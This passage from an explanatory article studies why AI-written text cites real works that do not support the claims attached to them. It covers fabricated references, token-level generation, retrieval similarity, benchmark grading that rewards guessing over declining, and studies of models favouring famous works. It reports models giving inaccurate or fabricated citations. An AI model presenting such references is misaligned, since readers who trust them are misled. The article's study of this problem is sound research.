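# Misaligned citations: why AI-written text cites real works that do not support it

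## What a misaligned citation is

A misaligned citation gives the correct author and year for a real work, but the work does not support, or only partly supports, the claim it is cited for. People made such citations long before computers did, but the problem has become a new concern because many people now write with large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce references as fluently as prose.

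Most public alarm has been about a different fault, the fabricated reference, which names a work that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report on an analysis by the journal Nature, which estimated that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid AI-generated references. Anyone who looks up a fabricated reference has a good chance of catching it, but because a misaligned citation points to a real work, catching it requires reading that work.

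The term "misaligned citation" comes from Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture at the University of Bergen. In "LLMs are metaphor machines", a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, Rettberg discusses an article by Robert Atkinson on digital temporality, the ways in which digital technology changes how people experience and organise time. Atkinson cites a 2017 paper by the geographer Rob Kitchin but omits Kitchin's 2023 book on digital time. In Rettberg's view, the reference names the right scholar but cites the wrong work.

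Leaving out the 2023 book does not by itself make the 2017 citation misaligned, though. To establish that, someone has to compare the 2017 paper with the sentence that cites it. The omission does suggest limited knowledge of the field. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, distinguish two errors that authors make when they cite famous figures and overlook original sources. They credit the wrong person, and they reveal a limited understanding of the scholarship. Kitchin gets the credit either way, so only the second error could apply here.

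The reference also doesn't show who or what picked it. A scholar working from an old reading list or from memory of a talk could easily cite Kitchin's earlier paper and miss the later book, and so could a language model. The example is Rettberg's interpretation of a published text, and the mismatch cannot prove that Atkinson used AI.

It still matters, because readers trust a text for its references before anyone checks them. In *On citations AI and not reading* (2025), Martin Paul Eve admits to relying on this as an editor. One of the first checks on a manuscript at the journal Orbit is whether it has an adequate and comprehensive reference system, and Eve finds that this works fairly well as a first sweep. The check depends on a full set of references being hard to produce without reading, so it catches much less once a program can produce one in seconds.

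### Orbital argumentation

Rettberg builds on an idea from John Gallagher, a writing scholar in Illinois. In *The orbital argumentation of AI writing*, Gallagher argues that language models do make arguments, but peculiar ones in which the text orbits its subject without ever touching it. The result reads, in Gallagher's words, like the work of someone who "didn't do the reading but did manage to skim it". One of the examples is an AI-written summary that mentions a document's "insights" without stating what they are. Such prose seems correct on a quick read, but a slower reader notices that the sentences do not connect.

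Gallagher's main example is a pair of maps. In the week of 18 August 2025, Gallagher asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, to draw Illinois with its cities labelled. It drew the state as a rectangle, with nearly correct coordinates and the cities roughly where they would be if Illinois were that shape. Asked for a map of the United States with states and capitals, it drew decent outlines, including a good one of Illinois, but the labels were absurd. Gallagher thinks the maps make visible a flaw that readers overlook in prose, where a sentence can be on roughly the right subject and still have no substance.

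The description is sharp, and many people who have read AI-written summaries will recognise it. But it is thin evidence about how models write sentences, because it rests on two pictures made by one model in one week, and drawing is quite different from composing an argument. Gallagher also concedes that people do the same thing, and recalls a college friend, Graham, who was very good at writing about books he had never read. Graham picked out passages, connected them with vague claims, and usually got a good grade. Gallagher even offers a modest defence of the practice, which is that bureaucratic documents nobody will read closely are supposed to avoid getting to the point. Gallagher's distinction between Graham and the model is that a person who argues has something at stake, while the model has nothing.

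Rettberg extends Gallagher's idea to citations, which Gallagher does not discuss. An orbital citation names an author who belongs to the field and a work on roughly the right subject, but gives no reason to believe the sentence it is attached to. Graham could have written such a citation too. It is a sign that the writer did not read the source closely, and hurried students and language models both often cite works they have not read.

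Rettberg also proposes a cause, which is that a language model picks references by statistical pattern and the closeness of tokens, without regard to what the argument requires. Judging this explanation takes some knowledge of how language models work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible continuation is. It works in tokens, which are the pieces into which the program cuts text before processing it. A short common word is usually a single token; a rare surname may break into several. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

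P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The program then selects one token, usually a probable one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It produces an essay this way, including the references. Many recent models write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer, or stop to run a search. Those steps can greatly improve the answer by giving the same loop more tokens to build on.

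The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run an enormous amount of text through it. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Further rounds of training reward helpful or correct answers. By the end, the parameters encode a great deal about grammar, facts, styles of argument, and which authors scholars tend to cite for what.

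A model's parametric memory is what it can reproduce from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. A model may be able to recite a famous abstract word for word but remember little of an obscure paper, perhaps only the author's name and a few related topics. Some experiments isolate this kind of memory. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* describes one that used papers from four AI conferences, published after GPT-4's training cutoff. The researchers removed the in-text citations and asked models to suggest the missing references without searching.

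The alternative is to put the source in the context window, which is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, any documents the user supplied, and whatever the model has written so far. If Kitchin's 2023 book is in the window, the model can work from the book's sentences. Otherwise, everything the model writes about the book has to come from parametric memory.

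In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages that seem to match the user's question and places them in the model's context window. The model then writes an answer from them, often with a reference after each sentence. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay recalls concluding in late 2022 that this design was the future, because an answer grounded in retrieved text should contain far fewer references to papers that do not exist. This reasoning is sound, since a search system returns only what is in its index and, with some exceptions, indexed works exist. But retrieval does not guarantee that a passage supports the sentence the model writes from it.

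How does the search system decide that a passage matches? Many systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that stands for a text. A separate round of training arranges these lists so that texts used in similar ways receive similar numbers. A list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed starting point, and the usual way of comparing two texts is to ask how nearly their arrows point in the same direction. The measure is called cosine similarity:

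cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction, a·b, is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where the length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

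If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a document has the embedding (4, 3), their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A second document at (−4, 3) gives a dot product of −12 + 12 = 0, so its similarity is 0 and the system ranks it below the first. Doubling the first document's numbers to (8, 6) doesn't change its similarity, because the dot product and the document vector's length both double.

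Swapping a and b in the formula leaves the result unchanged, so the question is exactly as similar to the document as the document is to the question. Evidential support is not symmetrical in this way. A careful count of library books can support the claim that a policy worked, but the bare claim gives nobody a reason to believe the count. A symmetrical score may therefore be useful for finding evidence, but it cannot be a measure of support.

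### Rettberg's explanation as a hypothesis

With these parts in view, "statistical pattern and closeness of tokens" turns out to cover two different mechanisms.

One hypothesis involves parametric memory. Suppose a model has just generated a sentence about digital technology and time, followed by an opening bracket and the name Kitchin, and must now generate a year. A 2017 paper has had six more years than a 2023 book to collect citations, so it has had more chances to appear next to Kitchin's name in the training text. Unless something in the sentence favours the book, 2017 may well be the more probable year. The hypothesis would explain a reference like the one in Atkinson's article this way, if a model had written it. This example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that the mechanism was at work.

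The other kind of closeness arises in search, where the system fetches a document because its embedding points in roughly the same direction as the question's. The document may never have been in the model's training data. Either process can produce a misaligned citation, but the remedies differ because better search does little for a model that is writing from memory, and improving the model's memory does not fix how the search system ranks documents.

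Rettberg's appeal to learned statistical patterns cannot by itself explain the wrong references, because everything a language model writes comes from such patterns, including the references it gets right. The hypothesis also needs the claim that these patterns track which names and topics occur together but not which findings bear on which claims. That claim may be true, but it does not follow from how developers train the models. *Against LLM reductionism* makes the general point that training on next-token prediction profoundly shapes what a model produces, but does not reveal how the model works inside or settle what abilities can arise from such training. Training a network to predict the text of scholarly articles might reward it for representing, in some form, what the cited papers found.

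The dispute can therefore be tested. One test is to ask a model for five references for a claim, then reverse the claim and ask again. If the model selects by association alone, the list should barely change, since the topic and nearly all the words are the same. If it selects for support, some works should be replaced. An unchanged list is weaker evidence when the literature is small, because a careful scholar may cite the same few studies for a claim and against its opposite. A second test is to check whether models favour a much-cited work over a little-cited one when only the little-cited one contains the finding. The association account predicts that they often do.

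### Four questions about a reference

Judging a citation involves several questions, which can have different answers. Does the work exist? Is it relevant, or about the same subject as the claim? Does it support the claim by giving a reason to believe that particular claim? Did it shape the claim, or did the writer add it afterwards?

An invented example shows how they differ. A report says "Public libraries that abolish fines for late books get more of those books back" and cites five references. Someone who tracked down all five, and could ask the writer how each came to be cited, might find the following.

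| What the reference leads to | Exists? | Relevant? | Supports the claim? | Shaped the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A count of overdue books returned at forty libraries before and after they dropped fines, showing a rise; the writer took the claim from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plausible title in a real journal that never published it | No | No | No | No |
| A study of software libraries, the collections of ready-made code that programmers reuse | Yes | No | No | No |
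| A survey asking librarians whether they approve of fines; the writer misremembered it as a count of books | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A second count of returned books with the same result, which the writer found after finishing the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The study of software libraries and the survey of librarians are the misaligned citations. The survey is harder to catch because its title would mention libraries and fines, so a reader skimming the reference list would not question it. Partial support is even harder to catch. If the forty libraries had counted only children's books, the first reference would support the sentence only for children's books.

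Whether a cited work exists is usually easy to determine, but there are border cases. Naddaf and Quill describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who works on spotting fabricated papers, received a notice from Google Scholar that the International Dental Journal had published an article citing him. He did not recognise the reference as his own work, but its title resembled that of a preprint, a paper made public without formal publication, which he had posted in 2021. A researcher who counts fabricated references has to decide whether to treat such a case as a garbled reference to a real work or as an invented work that resembles a real one. Tay also cautions that a work that exists is not necessarily a good one, since it may be a retracted paper or the product of a paper mill, a business that sells bogus research articles.

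Most of the trouble comes from works that are relevant to a claim but don't support it, as in the survey example. A paper can share a claim's subject and vocabulary, and even come from the same circle of researchers, yet report the opposite result. Occasionally a work on a different subject does support a claim. A statistics textbook, for example, might justify a step in an argument about library fines without mentioning libraries. Checking relevance is therefore a good first filter, but it doesn't replace reading the passage.

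The last question is whether the cited source influenced what the writer wrote, which may be called causal faithfulness. Tay uses "citation unfaithfulness" for a real work that does not support the claim, while other researchers keep "faithfulness" for influence. Support and influence are independent. The writer of the library report was influenced by the survey but got it wrong, and the second count of returned books is good evidence but did not influence what the writer wrote. Writing a claim first and then finding a source for it is called post-rationalisation, and the source may still support the claim. But readers tend to assume that the writer went from the source to the claim, and would probably trust the claim less if they learned that the writer looked for a source afterwards.

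The questions also call for different kinds of checking. A reader can usually find out whether a work exists from a catalogue, and can often tell whether it is relevant from the abstract. To judge support, the reader has to compare the relevant passage with the exact wording of the claim. Causal faithfulness is the hardest to check from the text, because a finished article does not record how a reference came to be there. For example, a reader with both texts can decide whether Kitchin's 2017 paper supports Atkinson's sentence, but cannot tell from them how the article came to cite it.

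## How a model writes a reference from memory

Without search, a model writes a reference token by token, like everything else it writes. Suppose it has just written a claim and an opening bracket. A surname comes next and then a year, and further down, in the reference list, a title. The probability of the whole reference is the product of these steps:

P(reference | context) = P(author | context) × P(year | author, context) × P(title | author, year, context)

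The vertical bar means "given", and the context is all the text before the reference, including the claim that needs a source. Strictly, each token has its own factor, but the factors for the tokens of a long surname multiply together in the same way.

A model can name the right author but cite the wrong work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model has a 0.30 probability of naming the leading scholar on the subject. This scholar wrote an older paper that hundreds of articles mention and a recent book that contains the finding in the claim. After writing the surname, the model has a 0.60 probability of giving the older paper's year and title, and a 0.10 probability of giving the book's. The overall probability is then 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for the paper and 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 for the book.

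So the model is six times as likely to cite the paper as the book. The correct surname doesn't distinguish them, because they share it. Once the model has written the older year in the text, the title that goes with that year becomes by far the most probable one in the reference list. The finished entry may contain no mistakes. A model that reasons at length before answering can list several candidates first, but without search they come from the same memory.

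The 0.60 and the 0.10 depend on the context, which includes the claim. If training has tied the finding to the book, a sentence that states the finding might raise the book to 0.70 and lower the paper to 0.10. The same multiplication then gives 0.21 for the book and 0.03 for the paper. The formula alone therefore can't show whether models choose references for support. That depends on how strongly the wording of the claim affects the probabilities, compared with how strongly repetition of the older paper does.

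### Famous works and obscure ones

Repetition affects whether a model can reproduce a reference correctly. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. For the papers that existed, Niimi compared the embedding of the generated record with that of the real one. The cosine similarity between them rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in the paper's citation count, and its correlation with the logarithm of that count was 0.75.

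When a model remembers a work poorly, it fills the gaps with pieces of other works. Asked about a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 cited a paper that does not exist. The reference combined some author names from one real study, the beginning of a title from another, and the name of a real journal.

Niimi puts the start of the shift from this kind of improvising to recitation at around 90 citations, and near-verbatim recall at 1,248. The higher number deserves little weight because it is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, rounds it to about 1,000. Even heavily cited papers can be recalled wrongly. GPT-4.1 garbled the record of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' "Generative adversarial networks" (2020), which had 19,612 citations. It got the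 authors right but added a false subtitle, "A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi suggests that similar records interfere with one another, since Goodfellow had published a paper with nearly the same title in 2014 and there are surveys with similar wording.

Some parts of a record are easier to recall than others. In Niimi's sample, titles and first authors became reliable at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. The year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi infers that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was busiest. This would matter a great deal for author-year citations, which use the year to identify the work, but the result may instead be due to the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and used 2023 as the sample year in its template. All four records that Niimi analyses as representative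 errors are dated 2023.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 computer-science references from memory, and years were no harder to get right than titles. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 40.2% of titles and 40.6% of years right when asked for fifteen references at a time. It got only 13.1% of author fields right, probably because a long list of names leaves many chances for error, and every field was correct in 8.0% of its references. Across the models, accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply, which is a good reason not to ask a model for a long bibliography from memory.

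A model can replace an unfamiliar name with a more familiar one even when it has a search tool. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 web search and vague descriptions of real papers to look up. In one case the model changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad's name to "Manal Abu Hammad", which Szeider reads as a "correction" to a more common name. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a large scale, with fabricated references disproportionately crediting scholars who are already prominent. When models suggest real works, they also tend to favour highly cited ones.

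The famous work is often the right one to cite for a claim. But when the right source is obscure, the model may be unable to reproduce its reference, and is more likely to cite a famous work on the same subject.

### How often the work exists

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, measured how often models come up with works that exist. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30, with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on in some runs and off in others. The design called for 375,440 citations, and the team could extract 331,809 from the models' answers. Software then looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. It accepted a reference if the closest title it found was more than 90% similar, letter by letter. Half of the references (50.29%) failed. The models differed enormously:

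| Model | Released | References with no matching title |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.84% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.47% |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | June 2025 | 94.93% |

The failure rate also varied by field, with averages across models ranging from 28.80% in computation and language to 80.19% in digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 27.61% failed, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. This fits the idea that models better recall papers that appear more often in their training data, and they cannot recall a paper published after that data ends. The titles that recurred across runs were famous ones, such as "U-Net" in computer vision.

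The rates are hard to interpret as a pure test of memory for two reasons. They combine runs with and without search, although Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two. The prompt itself also sometimes caused errors. Grok 4 Fast failed on every reference in artificial intelligence, mostly because it pieced titles together from the example papers in the prompt.

The larger gap is that the models received only the name of a field, with no claim for a reference to support. The software also compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors and year could pass. DeepSeek's 14.23% is a rate of fabrication and doesn't measure how many of the other references would support a sentence that cited them.

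Fabrication rates go out of date quickly. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found rates between 11.4% and 56.8% in 69,557 references from ten commercial models. More recently, Vladimir Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that the newest models hardly invented references any more in a Stanford retest of known language-model weaknesses. As fabrication becomes rare, real works that don't support the claim will make up a larger share of the remaining citation errors.

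In 2023 Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Szeider's summary, error rates fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved. They also found that a model would name different authors for the same fabricated paper in separate sessions, but the same authors within a session. The formula explains this. No author has a high probability for a paper that doesn't exist, but once a name is in the text it becomes part of the context for whatever follows.

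*This Reference Does Not Exist*, a workshop paper by Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024), found that GPT models improved much more at producing real titles than at choosing what to cite. The researchers gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the titles and abstracts of twenty recent computer-science papers and asked for ten works to cite in each. The share of suggestions with a real title rose from 37% for GPT-3 to 66% for GPT-4, but the share of those real works that also appeared in the paper's own bibliography rose only from 17% to 20%. When the task was to write a related-work section, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on real titles (72% against 30%) but worse on overlap with the bibliography (17% against 24%). The samples were small, the models are long obsolete, and the measure was harsh, since a good suggestion counted as a miss if the original paper hadn't cited it.

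### Why a model guesses

A model that cannot recall a source could leave the reference out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both main stages of training make this less likely.

During the first stage, the network learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a network cannot work them out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example. For such facts Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors:

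error rate ≥ singleton rate − correction terms

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The correction terms are small when the training data is large, there are many possible wrong answers, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning roughly that they match how often things turn out to be true. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

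The volume and page numbers of a rarely cited article are arbitrary, like a person's birthday. A title is less arbitrary because it relates to the contents, but models can still get it wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong answers.

The bound applies only to the base model from this first stage. Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame the limited success of this training on how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns zero. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the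 deduction is 9 points, so an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, and the model does better to decline.

Kalai and colleagues don't discuss misaligned citations, but their reasoning applies to them too. Suppose developers reward a model for citing works that exist, without checking whether those works support the claims they are cited for. The model's safest guess is then a famous work on the right subject, because it always passes the check for existence. Such training would reduce fabrication but could well increase misaligned citations. This is a conjecture that would need an experiment to test.

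### What the network computes before it writes

Predicting tokens does not rule out tracking whether a cited work supports a claim. Kalai and colleagues reject the general form of the argument that it does. Statistically, they write, the autocomplete view matters no more than the fact that "any human speaker produces one word at a time". A scholar who types an author-year citation also writes the name before the year, and one could write the scholar's probabilities as the same product. Token prediction is only the output step. Before each token, the network passes the text through dozens of layers of calculation, and some researchers have examined what those layers represent.

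In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at any time. Some components became active at names the model could recall facts about, such as the basketball player LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Others became active at names it could not, such as a made-up player called Wilson Brown and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

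These signals also influence the answer. When the researchers boosted the component for unknown names, the smaller model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. Boosting the component for known names had a weaker effect, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. A network that predicts tokens can therefore compute something about its own memory and use it. The study covered players, films, cities and songs, so it is still unknown whether scholarly works set off the same signals.

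*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has plenty of information about Obama, but it makes this mistake because Obama and Chicago appear together so often. The team put 12,293 factual questions to two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to see which wrong answers depended on it. The team classed errors that depended strongly on the name as "associated errors".

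Inside the network, associated errors look much like correct recall. Detectors that read LLaMA's internal state scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. After training to decline when wrong, the model refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones. Better grading may therefore reduce associated errors less than Kalai and colleagues would hope. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the best-known group of subjects and 1% of answers about the least-known.

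A misaligned citation resembles the Obama and Chicago example. The author is associated with the subject and the work is familiar, so the network has all the signals of successful recall and nothing triggers a warning. This is the best mechanistic support for Rettberg's explanation in the interpretability work described here, but only by analogy, since that work used questions about people and places.

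Chen and colleagues examined references by training simple classifiers on the internal state of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The classifiers could tell correct fields from incorrect ones, with scores of 0.81 to 0.92 on the same scale. A classifier trained on one field, such as titles, was nearly useless for another, such as authors, so there seems to be no single internal signal for a bad reference. The researchers then picked out 224 neurons, out of about 1.77 million, whose activity was associated with wrong titles. Multiplying that activity by four cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching the neurons off raised it to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Each condition involved only about a hundred references, so the gain from switching the neurons off is less certain than the drop from amplifying them. The classifiers detect whether a bibliographic record is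 correct. The prompts contained topics but no claims, so the experiments leave open whether the model represents a work's support for a claim at all.

### Training a model to cite from memory

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a token predictor can be trained to link findings to sources. They continued training small Qwen2.5 models on documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, along with invented documents that no model could have seen before. The models then had to answer questions and name the document behind each statement, without access to the documents.

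The simplest method, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each document. This roughly imitates how titles ordinarily appear alongside text in a model's training data. The alternative, active indexing, adds synthetic practice material about seven times the size of the original collection. Some of it trains the model to state what a document contains when given its title. The rest trains the model to attach the right titles to facts, often combined from several documents.

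Active indexing worked much better. On questions about scientific papers, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of correct citations rose from 2.4% to 32.6%, and on the invented documents it rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. GPT-4.1, without any such training, scored 93.0 for accuracy on the scientific questions, against the small model's 66.6, but got none of the citations right. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers restricted the small models to titles in the collection and could not do that with GPT-4.1. Still, it is striking that a model can answer so accurately without being able to identify the sources.

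Huang and colleagues tested whether the trained model was only matching words in the answer with words in the titles, using a version of the experiment with only the invented documents. They ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar their embeddings were to each question and answer. The correct title came 208th on average, so picking the nearest title would rarely have worked. The model's citations were correct 55.9% of the time where the title was a strong clue, and 40.0% of the time in the group where it was the weakest clue. Similarity helped, but the model had also learned which facts belonged to which document. This is strong evidence against the claim that next-token training cannot produce such links.

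Another of the researchers' tests shows why ordinary training may not teach a model to cite the sources of its answers. In passive indexing, the model read the same documents repeatedly. Its ability to name a document when shown the full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its ability to name the document behind an answer it had just given fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the model scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

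In the main tests, which used the whole collection, most citations from even the actively trained 7-billion-parameter model were still wrong. The model could not fabricate a reference, because it could write only titles from the collection. On open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, an automatic checker found that 29.3% of its citations supported the statement they came with. The rest led to real documents that, as far as the checker could tell, did not support the statement.

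## How lists of model-chosen references compare with human ones

One way to picture Rettberg's explanation is as a hidden network inside the model, where works on similar subjects lie close together and the model fills a bibliography with the nearest ones. Nobody has observed such a network choosing references, but researchers have compared the lists that models produce with those that human authors wrote for the same papers. If this picture is right, a model's list should stay on topic and lean towards widely cited works.

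### References for 10,000 papers

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, randomly selected 10,000 papers published in top-quartile journals between 1999 and 2021 from SciSciNet, a large database of scientific publications. They gave GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for references "that would be relevant to this paper", as many as its real bibliography contained. The model had no search tool, so it had to produce the references from what it had learned in training.

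The prompt is a request for relevant works and contains no claim, so the answers can't show whether GPT-4o would pick a work that supports a particular sentence.

GPT-4o returned 274,497 references, and software matched 116,939 of them (43%) to a record in SciSciNet. A match required a nearly identical title and roughly similar authors, so the count slightly understates how many of the works are real. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, all 42 that the software had accepted existed, and so did five of the 58 it had rejected. A larger share of the references existed in the humanities and social sciences than in the exact sciences, partly because work in those fields cites older publications.

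Of the existing references that GPT-4o suggested, only 8.78% were also in the focal paper's own bibliography. This is still far above chance, since the average overlap was 0.04% when Algaba and colleagues randomly reassigned the real bibliographies within each field. GPT-4o suggested 28.70% of the existing references for more than one focal paper.

To measure how well the references fitted the subject, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the embedding of each reference's title and that of the focal paper's title and abstract. GPT-4o's references were about as close to the focal paper as the human ones, and much closer than random references from the same field. The references with no match in the database scored slightly higher than the existing ones. This makes sense, since a model can fit an invented title to the abstract. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show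 that a reference supports the text citing it, since even a work that doesn't exist can score well.

### Famous works, again

Of GPT-4o's references that exist, about 90% were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top hundredth, more than twice the human share. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of advantage the Matthew effect in 1968. Prominent work attracts credit because it is prominent, and that credit makes it more prominent. Human authors contribute to the effect too, but GPT-4o's references intensified it.

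The comparison could be unfair because a human bibliography includes minor works cited for some detail. To check, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's references to works that exist with an equal number of the most-cited works from each human bibliography. GPT-4o's references were still more cited in most fields, though the difference was not statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine.

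The software is also more likely to count an obscure work as non-existent, because models garble obscure references more often. This bias may explain why the references it counted as existing had shorter titles and fewer authors than the human ones (typically one to three authors, against two to six), since Algaba and colleagues point out that longer strings are harder to learn and to reproduce without error. The non-existent references made GPT-4o's suggestions more recent overall than the human references, while the existing ones had the same median year as the human ones.

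Models may choose famous works, or they may reproduce only the famous ones correctly. Naser's audit of ten newer models offers a hint. The median citation count of the references that Naser could confirm ranged from 359 for kimi-k2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, while the medians for the four fields in the audit lay between 50 and 100. If faulty recall fully explained this tilt toward famous works, the models that fabricate most would show it most strongly, because only their most famous references would be correct.

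Naser found the reverse at the extremes, where the two models with the highest fabrication rates had the lowest medians. Perhaps the more reliable models fabricate less partly because they stick to famous works, which may be the safest guesses, but ten models are too few to settle this.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave models real papers to choose from, so the models did not have to recall any. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both famous and obscure work. Each prompt showed 30 of these papers, chosen at random, with their real titles and abstracts but invented authors, random years and no citation counts. The model had to write a short review or position piece that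 cited at most ten of them. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did this 120 times.

Each model's twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had picked at random. Although each paper was available to cite about 30 times, every model had between two and twenty papers that it never cited. The models also tended to cite the same papers. Their citation rates for the 120 papers had an average correlation of 0.65, and the correlation was almost as high between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

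A shared preference like this is the closest thing in these studies to the hidden network, but it does not depend on particular words. The models favoured work on core methods and tended to pass over applications such as 3D object detection. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when other models paraphrased all the titles and abstracts. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved each title and abstract to another paper's place in the experiment but left the invented author and year where they were, the preference moved with the text. These results count against a crude version of "closeness of tokens", in which the model matches surface wording.

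The invented names and years, mostly the names, still accounted for around 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. This was a small effect of pure association, since a random surname has no bearing on whether a paper is worth citing.

Eight human experts completed 53 of the same prompts and showed no comparable preference. The twelve papers they cited most received 18.9% of citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance. However, one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison is largely between eleven models and one person.

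Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where the models' preference comes from. The models may have learned it from decades of human citations, or they may each have developed similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. The preference also appeared only when models were limited to ten citations. In trial runs without that limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. The preference therefore works rather like a tie-breaker among relevant papers. Nobody gave the models a claim that only an unfavoured paper could support, the case that would matter most for misaligned citations.

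### The shape of a reference list

A citation graph represents each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points. In the graph of a single bibliography, the focal paper links to every work it cites, and some of those works link to each other. References on a narrow question usually form a dense web. Random references from a broad field rarely cite one another, so their graph looks like a star with the focal paper in the middle.

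The clustering coefficient measures part of this difference. For a point with d neighbours, it is

C = 2e / (d(d − 1))

where e is the number of links among those neighbours. The formula gives the share of possible links between neighbours that actually exist. If a focal paper cites four works and three pairs of them are linked, C is (2 × 3)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. In a pure star, C is 0 for the focal paper.

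In a workshop paper, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2025) found that model-suggested references for AI conference papers closely resembled human ones on measures like this. Their follow-up, *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (2026), tested whether a program could tell the two apart. The team reused the 10,000 focal papers and GPT-4o's suggestions from Algaba and colleagues. For each paper, they built one graph from the human references and another from the suggested works that existed, using SciSciNet for the links between works.

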